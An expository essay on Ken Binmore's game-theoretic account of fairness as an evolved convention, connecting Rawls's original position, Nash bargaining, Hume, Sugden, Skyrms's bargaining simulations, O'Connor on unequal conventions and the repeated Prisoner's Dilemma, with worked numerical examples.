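# Evolved fairness and the social contract: Ken Binmore's theory linking Rawls's original position to Nash bargaining

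## What are the original position and the Nash bargaining solution?

Ken Binmore, a British economist and game theorist, has developed an evolutionary theory of fairness in the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and, more briefly, in *Natural Justice* (2005). He holds that fairness norms are conventions produced by biological and cultural evolution, and that they share one underlying form. To describe that form, he uses some game theory to connect the original position with the Nash bargaining solution. The original position comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what place they would have in it. He meant it as a test of justice. The Nash bargaining solution comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked what deal two rational people would strike if each wanted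 as much as possible. Nash was predicting the result of hard bargaining, and Rawls thought that theories of bargaining could not explain what justice is.

### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game is any situation in which people or animals interact. Each player has strategies, or plans of action, and every combination of strategies leads to an outcome that gives each player a payoff. Binmore (2007) explains in *The Origins of Fair Play* that payoffs usually measure utility, not money. Utility is an abstract quantity whose average a consistent person behaves as if trying to maximize. This person need not be selfish. For someone who cares only about her children, utility is higher when they do better.

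The numbers on such a scale come from choices between gambles. Suppose that Adam's utility is 16 for one meeting place, 22 for a second and 28 for a third. Since 22 is halfway between 16 and 28, Adam is indifferent between getting the second place for certain and tossing a fair coin to decide between the other two. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. An economist could double all of Adam's numbers or add ten to each, and they would still represent the same preferences. This method therefore gives no basis for treating one unit of Adam's utility as equal to one unit of Eve's.

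A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by switching alone. Binmore gives two reasons for caring about such equilibria. First, if a game has a rational solution, it must be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player who knew the solution would have reason to depart from it. Second, an evolutionary process that keeps adjusting strategies toward higher payoffs can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, even if the players understand nothing about their situation. The second reason matters more for a theory about the origins of fairness.

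A two-person bargaining problem is simpler than a game because it leaves out strategies. It consists of a feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs the two people could reach by agreement, and a status quo, the pair they return to if they do not agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from the feasible set. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore different from a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies.

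### The Meeting Game

In an example from Binmore's *Natural Justice*, two players want to meet at one of ten places. Adam prefers the high-numbered places and Eve the low-numbered ones. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2, so the status quo is (4, 2). Ślepowroński reprints the example's payoffs in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*. The table adds columns for each player's gain over the status quo, the product of the two gains, and the sum of the two payoffs.

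| Location | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Product of gains | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36 | −4 | 34 | – | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 2 | 34 | 68 | 42 |
| 3 | 16 | 34 | 12 | 32 | 384 | 50 |
| 4 | 19 | 32 | 15 | 30 | 450 | 51 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 28 | 504 | 52 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 576 | 54 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | 600 | 56 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | 576 | 58 |
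| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 52 |
| 10 | 46 | 0 | 42 | −2 | – | 46 |

Suppose first that Adam and Eve must each choose a place without talking. If Eve is going to location 5, Adam's best reply is to go there too, because meeting her gives him 22 instead of 4. Eve's best reply is also to go to location 5 if Adam is going there, so meeting there is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of all eight locations from 2 to 9. Meeting at location 1 is not an equilibrium because Adam would rather miss Eve than meet her there, and meeting at location 10 is not one because Eve would rather miss Adam.

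Bargaining solutions give more precise answers. Binmore (2006) uses three of them in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, and in the Meeting Game they lead to three neighbouring places.

The egalitarian solution is the best feasible agreement at which the two gains over the status quo are in a fixed ratio. Binmore sets this ratio using social indices, which are numbers that divide each person's payoff when it is compared with another person's. If the indices are equal, the gains must be equal, as they are at location 6, where Adam and Eve each gain 24. Location 6 also maximizes the smaller of the two gains.

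The utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of payoffs, each divided by its owner's index. With equal indices, this is location 8, where the payoffs add up to 58. Between locations 3 and 8, Adam gains 3 units for every 2 that Eve gives up, so the sum keeps rising. It falls from location 8 to 9 because Eve loses 10 units and Adam gains only 4.

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains:

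(Adam's payoff − 4) × (Eve's payoff − 2)

The product is 30 × 20 = 600 at location 7, compared with 576 at locations 6 and 8. In Nash's theory, the parties can also agree to toss a coin between places, which adds all the averages of the listed points to the feasible set but changes none of the three answers here.

### Nash's axioms

Nash did not begin with the product. In *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) he imagined two highly rational people who know each other's tastes and are equally skilled at bargaining. He wrote down conditions that their agreement should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Three of the conditions appear in his paper as numbered assumptions, and the remaining one follows from the way he measures utility. Under their modern names they are:

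- Pareto efficiency. The parties do not settle on a deal if some other feasible deal would give both of them more.
- Symmetry. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Independence of utility scale. A change in the zero or the unit of either party's utility scale does not change the deal they make.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some options disappear, but the deal that the parties would have made is still available, they still make it.

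The Meeting Game illustrates the proof. Scale independence allows us to divide Adam's gains by 30 and Eve's by 20, which turns location 7 into the point (1, 1). On the new scales, the two gains add up to 2 at each of locations 3 to 8 and to less than 2 at the other four. We can then construct a larger, symmetrical bargaining problem that contains all ten locations and has no point where the gains add up to more than 2. In this larger problem, symmetry requires equal gains, and efficiency requires that each gain be 1. The real problem has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives Adam and Eve choose that point, which is location 7.

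The argument works for any problem of this kind. Once the point with the largest product of gains is at (1, 1), no feasible point can have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, got the same solution after replacing the efficiency axiom with individual rationality, roughly the requirement that bargaining leaves no party worse off than the status quo. Critics have mostly attacked another axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, the pair would still meet at 7 if locations 8, 9 and 10 closed, even though Adam would lose the places he likes best and one might expect his bargaining position to weaken.

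Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, defends the axiom by looking at how people might negotiate. In a model Nash had supplied, Adam and Eve name their demands simultaneously. If the demands are feasible together, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both fall back to the status quo. When they are certain about what is feasible, this game has many equilibria, because in any efficient split each demand is a best reply to the other. If they are slightly uncertain, so that a higher demand carries a higher risk of no deal, every equilibrium lies close to the Nash bargaining solution.

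Bargainers with equal power reach the Nash bargaining solution because it is the only deal from which neither can press for a given percentage more at less risk than the other. At location 7, a 10 per cent rise in Adam's gain is 3 units and would reduce Eve's by 2, which is also 10 per cent. At location 8, a 10 per cent rise in Eve's gain is only 1.6 units and would reduce Adam's by 2.4, which is under 7 per cent, so Eve can press for more at less risk than he can.

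Other rules of negotiation can lead to a different bargaining solution, as in a game devised by the economist Hervé Moulin that Binmore discusses. Its players first bid for the right to make a proposal, and a referee then runs a lottery to settle the outcome. Binmore objects that nobody has explained where the referee came from or why the players obey him. His preference for Nash's solution therefore rests on a judgement about which negotiations are natural, and he grants that no bargaining solution is right in every context. When power is unequal, the natural extension of Nash's solution uses a weighted version of the Nash product, in which the stronger party's gain counts for more.

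He also insists that the solution has no merit as an ethical ideal. Ethical judgements, in his view, require comparing Adam's utility with Eve's, and Nash's axioms exclude this. For example, if all of Adam's payoffs doubled, including his status quo payoff, every product in the table would double and location 7 would still have the largest. The product is used to predict what two self-interested optimizers would agree to, and disliking the prediction doesn't show that it is wrong.

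### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) revived the idea of a social contract to develop an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total or average well-being. His contract is hypothetical. In the original position, people must agree on the basic principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, tastes or idea of a good life. The veil is meant to stop them from tailoring principles to their own case. A man who knew that he was rich might call taxes for welfare unjust, but he would probably argue the opposite if he knew that he was poor.

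Rawls argued that people in this position would choose two principles. The first, which takes priority, secures equal basic liberties for everyone. The second permits social and economic inequalities only under certain conditions. One of these, which he called the difference principle, is that the better prospects of those at the top must also improve the prospects of those at the bottom. For example, an entrepreneur may have better prospects than an unskilled labourer if removing the difference would make the labourer even worse off.

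The economist John Harsanyi had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same starting point. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, pointed out that he had used the idea of the original position in 1953, before Rawls and without the name. William Vickrey had an earlier version in 1945, as De Coninck and Van De Putte note in *Original position arguments* (2024). Harsanyi argued that a person who does not know who she will be should treat every identity as equally likely. If the society has *n* members with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, her expected utility is (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the society's average utility. Under orthodox decision theory, she should maximize expected utility, so she chooses the arrangement with the highest average.

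Rawls's parties use a different rule, maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. The two rules lead to different choices in the Meeting Game. Suppose that Adam and Eve have forgotten who is who, and treat their units of utility as comparable. By Harsanyi's rule, each expects 27 at location 6, 28 at location 7 and 29 at location 8, so they choose 8. By maximin, they consider only the lower payoff at each location, which is highest at location 6, at 26, so they choose 6. This example only illustrates the logic, because Rawls applied his principles to the main institutions of a society and measured people's shares in what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than in utility.

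Harsanyi thought maximin absurd as a rule of choice. In his example, a New Yorker is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only by flying there. Because the plane might crash, under maximin she compares the worst outcomes, a poor job and death, and stays in New York, however unlikely the crash and however much she wants to go. He thought the difference principle absurd too. In his second example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other also dying of cancer. Harsanyi argued that giving priority to the worse off means treating the cancer patient, although the drug would extend his life by only a few months and would return the other man to full health.

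Rawls had partly anticipated both objections. He never meant his principles for distributing particular goods among known individuals, so the doctor's case falls outside them. He also agreed that maximin is a poor guide in general. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), he defends it only for situations with three features: the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and faces alternatives with outcomes that she could hardly accept. He claims that the original position has all three to a high degree. If a utilitarian society might sacrifice some people's liberty for a larger total of utility, a person who could turn out to be one of them has good reason not to gamble.

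Rawls's case against using probabilities is weaker. He has to explain why someone who knows nothing about who she will be should not treat each identity as equally likely. He argues that ignorance is no real ground for assigning equal chances, and that the choice is so fundamental that people would want to be able to defend it to their descendants. The second argument is reasonable, but it brings a concern with justifying the choice to others into what was supposed to be a problem of self-interested choice. Rawls also concedes that if a utilitarian allowed for how strongly people behind the veil would dislike risk, she could end up very close to the difference principle in economic matters.

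De Coninck and Van De Putte have since worked out which rules for social choice an argument from the original position can support. Roughly, these are the rules under which it makes no difference which individual gets what, and in which circumstances. Judging by the average payoff and judging by the lowest payoff both meet this condition. The veil of ignorance by itself is therefore not enough to choose between them, because the result depends on how the people behind it handle uncertainty.

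Binmore sides with Harsanyi on the reasoning. He thinks Rawls avoided a utilitarian conclusion only by abandoning orthodox decision theory. But he also thinks Rawls had the better sense of where the original position leads in practice. He attributes this mismatch to an assumption both men made, that people would keep to the hypothetical deal even without external enforcement.

### Two kinds of contract theory

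Rawls and Nash both described agreements, and the difference between them recurs throughout modern social contract theory. Philosophers often distinguish contractarian theories, which descend from Thomas Hobbes, from contractualist theories, which descend from Immanuel Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) treats these labels as imprecise but useful. Older writers, including Harsanyi, use "contractarian" for the whole tradition.

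In a contractarian theory, people agree on rules because each expects to gain. The theorist assumes that the parties have no prior moral convictions and tries to show that a person with ordinary aims has reason to accept moral limits on her actions. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known recent example. In a contractualist theory, the parties are equals who owe one another a justification for the rules they live under. The theorist builds that equality into the setting of the agreement, for instance through a veil of ignorance, and then asks which principles the parties would accept. Rawls and Harsanyi are both contractualists, despite their disagreements, as is T. M. Scanlon.

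This division is why Rawls had no use for bargaining theory. He discusses a case that the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite analysed in 1955. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they must divide up the evenings on which each may play. If they cannot agree, both will play at once. Matthew prefers that to silence, but Luke would much prefer silence, so Matthew has the stronger threat. Braithwaite concluded that a fair division gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thought this was clearly wrong, because a person's capacity to make trouble is no ground for a larger share. In his view, bargaining theory cannot yield justice unless the bargaining starts from a status quo that is itself morally acceptable. He designed the original position to supply one, and he noted that the economist Amartya Sen had found Nash's solution ethically defective in a similar way.

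Binmore accepts the description of bargaining but draws a different lesson from it. He adopts the original position, the contractualists' favourite device, but gives it to players with contractarian motives, who will follow a fairness norm only while it suits them. This reflects a difference in purpose. Rawls asked which principles free and equal people would have reason to accept, while Binmore aims to describe what people are in fact doing when they share a dish at dinner or give way in traffic.

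Binmore believes that the members of any society could live together in many stable ways, and that fairness evolved as a means of settling on one. In his view, people who divide something fairly are implicitly working out the deal they would reach if their identities were then reassigned at random. He traces this ability to the food-sharing by which our ancestors insured one another against hunger, first within families and later with strangers. He argues that the form of the calculation is part of human nature, while each culture supplies its own social indices. Since no outside power enforced bargains in early human groups, he expects the result to be egalitarian in his sense, with gains in proportion to the indices. He also expects cultural evolution to keep adjusting the indices until the fair deal coincides with the Nash bargaining solution. In the Meeting Game, a society that began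 with equal indices would at first call location 6 fair, but over time its members would come to call location 7 fair.

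## How can justice be a convention?

Binmore admires the Scottish philosopher David Hume, whom he credits with holding the main ideas of his own approach two centuries before game theory existed. Hume's central claim about justice was that it rests on convention. People usually call a practice conventional when another would have worked just as well, as with driving on the left, so the claim can seem to rob justice of its moral importance. Hume thought that the rules against taking other people's things resemble the rule of the road in how they arise and why people first followed them. He explained separately why breaking them seems wrong and not merely inconvenient.

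### Hume on property

Hume used "justice" more narrowly than Rawls did, to mean that people hold their possessions securely, transfer them only by consent, and keep their promises. Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), explains how possession becomes secure.

Hume thought that philosophers had exaggerated human selfishness. Few people love anyone else more than themselves, but most people's kind affections together outweigh their selfish ones, and the typical head of a family spends most of his money on his wife and children. But this generosity doesn't reach far, and a man who raids a barn to feed his children threatens its owner as much as one who raids it for himself.

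The other source of trouble is scarcity. There are never enough possessions to go around, and they keep their value when someone else takes them. Nobody can take away a person's peace of mind, and an attacker who injures someone's body gains nothing he can use. Hume argued that justice would have no use if people were generous enough or goods plentiful enough. Nobody claims to own the air, and close friends stop distinguishing between what belongs to one and what belongs to the other.

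The remedy is for everyone to leave others with whatever they have acquired by luck or work. Each person sees that this is in his interest provided that the others do the same, and each lets the others know it. No one has to promise anything, and Hume could not have appealed to a promise anyway, because he thought promising was itself a convention that needed explaining. His example is two men rowing a boat, who pull together although neither has promised to. The rule about possessions gains force more slowly, as people learn from repeated experience the trouble that comes from breaking it. Hume thought that languages and money had developed in the same way.

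Single acts of justice can do harm. When an honest man returns a fortune to a miser or a fanatic, the public loses. Hume argued that the benefit comes from the whole scheme of justice, which people can have only if they follow general rules even in such cases.

Up to this point nobody has acted from a moral motive. Hume thought that self-interest was enough in a small group, where any theft visibly threatens the arrangement. In a tribe or a nation the damage from one theft is remote, and people lose sight of it when they are tempted themselves, though they still notice it when someone else steals. They object even if the theft does not affect them, because they share the victim's distress through sympathy, and Hume thought this uneasiness leads people to call the act a vice. They then apply the same standard to themselves, and parents, politicians and the wish for a good reputation strengthen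 the feeling. Hume was explaining how a moral sentiment arises, not deriving an "ought" from an "is".

The weak point in Hume's account of people's motives in large societies is his claim that each violation of the rules is still against the violator's long-term interest, because it undermines the general practice. Sugden, an economist who works in Hume's tradition and has criticized Binmore's version of it, finds this claim surprising, since Hume saw that people who all want a meadow drained may each leave the work to the others. Hume's practical answer was that large societies need governments to enforce the rules. Binmore can't use this answer for the fairness norms that interest him, because they have to be self-policing.

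### Lewis's definition and Sugden's driftwood

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Hume gave the first systematic analysis of social conventions, and the topic then lay dormant until the American philosopher David Lewis took it up in 1969. Lewis wanted to know how words could have conventional meanings when nobody could have agreed on them, since the first speakers would have needed a language in which to hold the discussion. He turned to coordination problems, in which each person wants to do whatever fits with what the others do, and more than one combination would fit. In Sugden's restatement, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention if:

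- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone prefers to conform, provided that everyone else does;
- everyone who conforms prefers that each of the others conform too;
- some other regularity could have served in its place.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone has reason to believe it, has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

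The Meeting Game fits the definition. If a population of Adams and Eves regularly meets at location 6, each goes there because the other will, each wants the other to turn up, and location 7 would also have worked. Meeting regularly at location 2 would be a convention too, although Adam gains only 2 over the status quo there and Eve gains 34. Hume adds the condition that everyone must be better off than they would be with no rule at all. Location 2 meets this condition because Adam gets 6 instead of 4, so a convention can benefit everyone and still be very unequal.

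Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, asked how such rules get started. In his example, people in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast followed a rule about driftwood without any formal institutions to back it. Whoever first reached a stretch of shore after high tide could gather the driftwood there into piles. If he put two stones on top of a pile, the others treated it as his, but he lost his claim if the wood was still there after two more high tides.

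Two people who want the same driftwood are in a situation that game theorists call hawk-dove, or Chicken. Each wants to insist while the other gives way, but if both insist, they fight and both lose. The rule "first come, first served" solves the problem by giving them different roles, so that the first to arrive insists and the latecomer gives way. Once most people follow the rule, a latecomer who insists gets a fight, and a first-comer who gives way loses wood they could have had without one.

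A convention starts to spread when some people believe that others follow it, and then reinforces itself. The early belief can come from analogy. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) quotes Sugden's account of coming for the first time to a bridge too narrow for two cars. He guessed correctly that the closer driver would go first, because he knew the same principle from elsewhere. Rules that people can easily recognize and apply to new cases therefore have a head start, even over rules that would serve everyone better.

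Sugden treats reciprocal help as another convention of this kind. Hume had described two farmers who need each other's help to bring in their harvests. Sugden gives an example with a larger group. In working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, workmates took up a collection for anyone too ill to work. In his model, the workers pay for a sick colleague who is in good standing, and anyone who fails to pay loses his good standing until he next makes a contribution that the rule requires. Suppose there are ten workers, a contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the recipient, and each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. A worker who refuses to pay saves 1. But there is a 9 per cent chance that the arrangement continues and he is the next to fall ill, in which case he loses nine contributions worth 18 in total. His expected loss is at least 1.62,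 so he does better to pay.

Sugden differs from Hume on how such practices acquire moral force. Hume thinks people disapprove of injustice because it harms society, whereas Sugden thinks disapproval starts with resentment. People feel resentment when they have good grounds to expect others to follow a rule and suffer because someone deliberately breaks it. Bystanders who follow the rule share the feeling, and people come to believe that they ought to conform. This psychology is more plausible, since few people who resent a queue-jumper have worked out how queuing benefits society. But it also implies that people can feel obliged to follow an unfair convention. If everybody meets at location 2, an Eve whose Adam stays away will resent it, however lopsided the arrangement is.

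### Vanderschraaf's mutual advantage

In *Strategic Justice*, the most ambitious recent theory in this tradition, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues that justice consists of conventions, which he defines broadly enough to cover games in which people's interests conflict. According to the summary of *Strategic Justice*, questions of justice arise only when people could reach any of several optimal conventions by contributing to a common surplus, and each contributor risks being let down by the others. A just convention must also leave everyone better off than Vanderschraaf's baseline, a free-for-all in which each person tries without restraint to gain at the others' expense.

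Vanderschraaf also defends the egalitarian bargaining solution (location 6 in the Meeting Game, if the social indices are equal) against Nash's. *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) supports Vanderschraaf's criticism of the usual arguments for Nash's solution, but finds weaknesses in his case for the egalitarian one.

Weithman (2021) contends that comparing conventions with a baseline is a plausible test of justice only if one already accepts certain principles, and that these principles are prior to the conventions. If he is right, justice cannot be entirely conventional.

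If justice is a system of mutual advantage, it is also unclear why people who cannot contribute, such as infants and those with severe disabilities from birth, should have any claims under it. Vanderschraaf answers with a game much like Sugden's sick fund, but adds a few members who can fall ill and can never pay. If the rule always counts these members as in good standing, a worker who refuses to support them loses his own standing. It is therefore in his interest to pay, and the rule is stable as long as there are not too many members who cannot pay.

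Sugden accepts the result but denies that the relationship is one of mutual advantage, because the able-bodied gain nothing from the people they support. He thinks that people would extend the scheme out of humanity, or because "everyone who is well must pay" easily becomes "everyone who is well must pay if they can". *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that such a theory can never protect vulnerable people from the objection that it cannot guarantee their protection. Vanderschraaf's example answers only the first objection, because a rule that excluded the same people would also be stable.

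### Dividing a cake

If so many conventions are possible, the popularity of equal division needs explaining. The American philosopher Brian Skyrms looked for an explanation in computer simulations of a bargaining game in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), and later extended this work with Jason Alexander. The game is a simple case of Nash's demand game, in which two people each ask for a share of a cake or a sum of money, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole is an equilibrium, so rationality alone does not favour half each. Yet people who play this game in experiments split equally.

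Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, start with a very large population whose members meet in random pairs to divide ten dimes. Each member's demand never changes. From one generation to the next, the share of the population that makes a given demand grows or shrinks in proportion to how much that demand has earned compared with the average. Biologists devised this rule, the replicator dynamics, for inheritance, but it can also describe people who imitate those who do well.

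For example, suppose that a third of the population asks for 4 dimes, a third for 5 and a third for 6. Those who ask for 4 always get it. Those who ask for 5 succeed against two people in three and earn 3.33 on average, and those who ask for 6 succeed only against people who ask for 4 and earn 2 on average. After one generation, about 43 per cent of the population asks for 4, 36 per cent for 5 and 21 per cent for 6. After two, the shares are 47, 38 and 15 per cent. By then so few people ask for 6 that asking for 5 earns 4.25 on average, which is more than asking for 4 does, and the fair dividers, who ask for 5, eventually take over the population.

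A population that starts with very few fair dividers can instead settle into a mix of modest and greedy players. If two thirds ask for 4 and one third ask for 6, both groups earn an average of 4, and a newcomer who asks for 5 earns only 3.33. This mix is stable even though it wastes part of the money, since everyone would earn 5 if they all asked for half.

The table gives the percentage of random starting points from which Alexander and Skyrms's simulated populations reached each final state. They ran the model of random meetings 100,000 times and a version with fixed neighbours 10,000 times.

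| Final state | Random partners | Fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 5 | 62.2 | 99.7 |
| Mix of 4 and 6 | 27.5 | 0.3 |
| Mix of 3 and 7 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Mix of 2 and 8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mix of 1 and 9 | under 0.1 | 0 |

When partners are paired at random, equal division is the most likely result, but more than a third of populations end in a mix of types. Random pairing is therefore a weak explanation of a norm that people in laboratory experiments follow almost without exception. Skyrms addressed this by adding correlation, which means that players meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Greedy players then do badly because they clash with each other, while fair dividers do well together.

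Fair dividers can invade a stable mix of demands for 4 and 6 once correlation exceeds about 13 per cent. Suppose that with probability *e* a player meets someone who makes the same demand, and that the remaining meetings are random. Modest players earn 4, so greedy players must meet them two thirds of the time to average the same. A newcomer who asks for 5 meets modest players as often as greedy players do and meets other fair dividers with probability *e*, so he earns 5(*e* + 2/3) on average. This is more than 4 once *e* exceeds 2/15. When *e* is 20 per cent, a few fair dividers can invade any of the mixes in the table.

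When players bargain with their neighbours, correlation arises without the modeller assuming it. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each bargained with the eight players around him and then copied the most successful of them if that player had done better. Equal division took over in about sixteen generations on average. It failed only when the random starting population included fewer than seventeen fair dividers.

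A patch of fair dividers spreads because those at its edge earn more than the greedy players next to them. In the most favourable case for a greedy player there, his five neighbours on his own side all ask for 4 and his other three ask for 5. He collects 6 dimes from each of the five and nothing from the three, for a total of 30. The fair divider facing him gets nothing from him but collects 5 dimes from each of the other seven neighbours, for a total of 35. The greedy player's neighbours therefore copy the fair dividers.

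The result depends heavily on who meets whom. When Alexander and Skyrms gave each player eight new random neighbours in every generation, the success rate fell back to between 68 and 70 per cent. They suggest that bargaining with neighbours is closer to the early conditions of human culture, which is reasonable but hard to check. Another remedy is to let players occasionally experiment at random. The economist Peyton Young proved that a population then spends almost all of its time at equal division in the very long run. Alexander and Skyrms reply that the wait may be absurdly long. A population of 10,000 would escape from the mix of 4 and 6 only if some 1,334 greedy players tried asking for 5 at the same moment.

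Other changes to the dynamics also matter. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* reports very different results when the strategies have a genetic basis. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) defends the replicator dynamics as a model of cultural imitation, but this defense answers the objection only if fairness spread through culture rather than genes.

In Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, preferences evolve. Some players care only about their own share, while others also dislike inequality and might value a quarter of the cake at only an eighth when the other player gets three quarters. Players learn from repeated bargaining within their lifetimes, and the types that collect more actual cake multiply. Players who dislike inequality take over from almost any starting point, but this result depends on the learning. Alexander, in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*,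 describes the aim of such work as explaining people's willingness to follow a principle by the principle's robustness. By that standard, the evidence for equal division is good but conditional, because equal division emerges easily under several plausible dynamics but is only the most likely of several outcomes under others.

### When people can see who belongs to which group

In all these simulations the players are interchangeable. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor reviews what happens when they are not. O'Connor takes up Carole Pateman and Charles Mills's complaint that social contract theory had ignored how thoroughly actual social contracts favour men over women and white people over others.

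In one example, players are either green or yellow, and pairs of them divide ten dimes by each asking for 3, 5 or 7. The colours mean nothing in themselves, but players can see them and treat the two groups differently. Within each group, players behave like any single population. Between the groups, three conventions are stable: both ask for 5, yellows ask for 7 and greens for 3, or the reverse. A green who asks a yellow for 5 when yellows ask for 7 gets nothing, so each green does best by accepting 3.

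Visible groups remove the main disadvantage of unequal division. In a single population, a mix of greedy and modest players wastes money whenever two of a kind meet. When colour settles who asks for how much, the demands always add up to ten. Colour is an arbitrary difference that settles who claims and who gives way, as arriving first does on the Yorkshire shore. Unlike the order of arrival, however, a person's colour never changes here. O'Connor cites models by Popa and colleagues in which people can change groups, and the unequal conventions disappear because everyone moves to the group that gets more. Sugden's account of resentment makes the picture bleaker, because a yellow who expects 7 and gets nothing when a green asks for 5 has the sort of grievance that, in his view, turns a habit into an obligation.

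How often inequality results depends on the model. In an early model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young, the two groups reached equal division more often than either unequal convention. Differences between the groups make inequality more likely. Suppose yellows have other resources and still get 2 when bargaining fails, while greens get nothing. A yellow then gains little by asking for a safe 3, and yellows tend to end up with the larger share. O'Connor suggests in *The Origins of Unfairness*, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, that this is why gender inequality became greater in societies that relied on big-game hunting or the plough, where one sex could control access to essential food.

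Group size can affect the outcome even when the groups have equal power. Members of a small group meet outsiders more often than members of a large group, so they learn how to deal with outsiders sooner. In many versions of the model, the small group settles early on modest demands, which the large group then learns to exploit. But the small group can gain the advantage if bold demands work better at the start. O'Connor cites an experiment by Mohseni and colleagues in which smaller groups tended to do worse.

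O'Connor concludes that we should expect unfair conventions wherever people recognize social categories. The models show that such conventions can arise without coercion or prejudice, but they do not show how much real inequality arose that way. Cochran and O'Connor (2018), in *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Norms*, also found that groups contributing equally in their simple models were much more likely to end up with unequal rewards than equal ones.

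Alexander and Skyrms deliberately chose the easiest problem of justice, in which two people with no special needs or claims divide a windfall and value the money equally. Wagner notes that simple bargaining models also leave out how the resource came to exist, although people often think that whoever baked the cake should have more of it. The Meeting Game is harder in another way, because Adam's and Eve's payoffs are on separate scales and there is no half to ask for. Imitation and experience could lead them to any of the eight equilibria, and they could not work out which one is fair from the equal-split convention that emerges readily with ten dimes.

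## Why would a society need fairness to choose between its equilibria?

In Binmore's theory, a society uses fairness to choose one equilibrium from many, which assumes that many exist. Drivers and driftwood gatherers do have several stable ways to behave, but in much of social life each person would do better by cheating, whatever the others do. Binmore handles such cases with the folk theorem from game theory. Roughly, if the same people keep meeting, almost any arrangement that benefits all of them can be an equilibrium.

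### The folk theorem

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a temptation to cheat. Adam and Eve each choose between "dove" (cooperating) and "hawk" (cheating). Binmore uses the following payoffs, with Adam's listed first.

| | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Adam plays hawk | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Eve plays dove, Adam gets 3 from hawk and 2 from dove. If she plays hawk, he gets 1 from hawk and nothing from dove. Hawk is better for him either way, and the same is true for her, so in the only Nash equilibrium they get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both played dove. Many scholars have looked for a reason why rational people would cooperate in this game. Binmore thinks there is none, and that the failure to cooperate needs no more explanation than why strong swimmers drown with their feet in concrete. If human life had been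 a single game of this kind, we would never have evolved as social animals.

Cooperation becomes possible when Adam and Eve play repeatedly and never know which round will be the last. Suppose each plays dove until the other plays hawk, and then always plays hawk. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. If both follow it, they get 2 in every round. If Adam plays hawk instead, he gets 3 in that round but at most 1 in each later round, so he gains 1 once and then loses at least 1 per round.

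Let *q* be the chance that any round is followed by another. The average number of rounds still to come is then *q*/(1 − *q*), which is at least 1 when *q* is at least one half. In that case, neither Adam nor Eve can gain by cheating, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument depends on people being patient, because someone who cares little about later rounds is in the same position as someone who is unlikely to reach them. It also depends on their being able to detect cheating. When *q* is 90 per cent, Adam can expect nine more rounds, so he loses 9 if he cheats and Eve is certain to notice. If she has only a one in twenty chance of noticing, his expected loss falls to 0.45, and he does better to cheat. Binmore thinks people in small foraging bands could watch one another closely enough, but the economists Paul Seabright and Herbert Gintis disagree.

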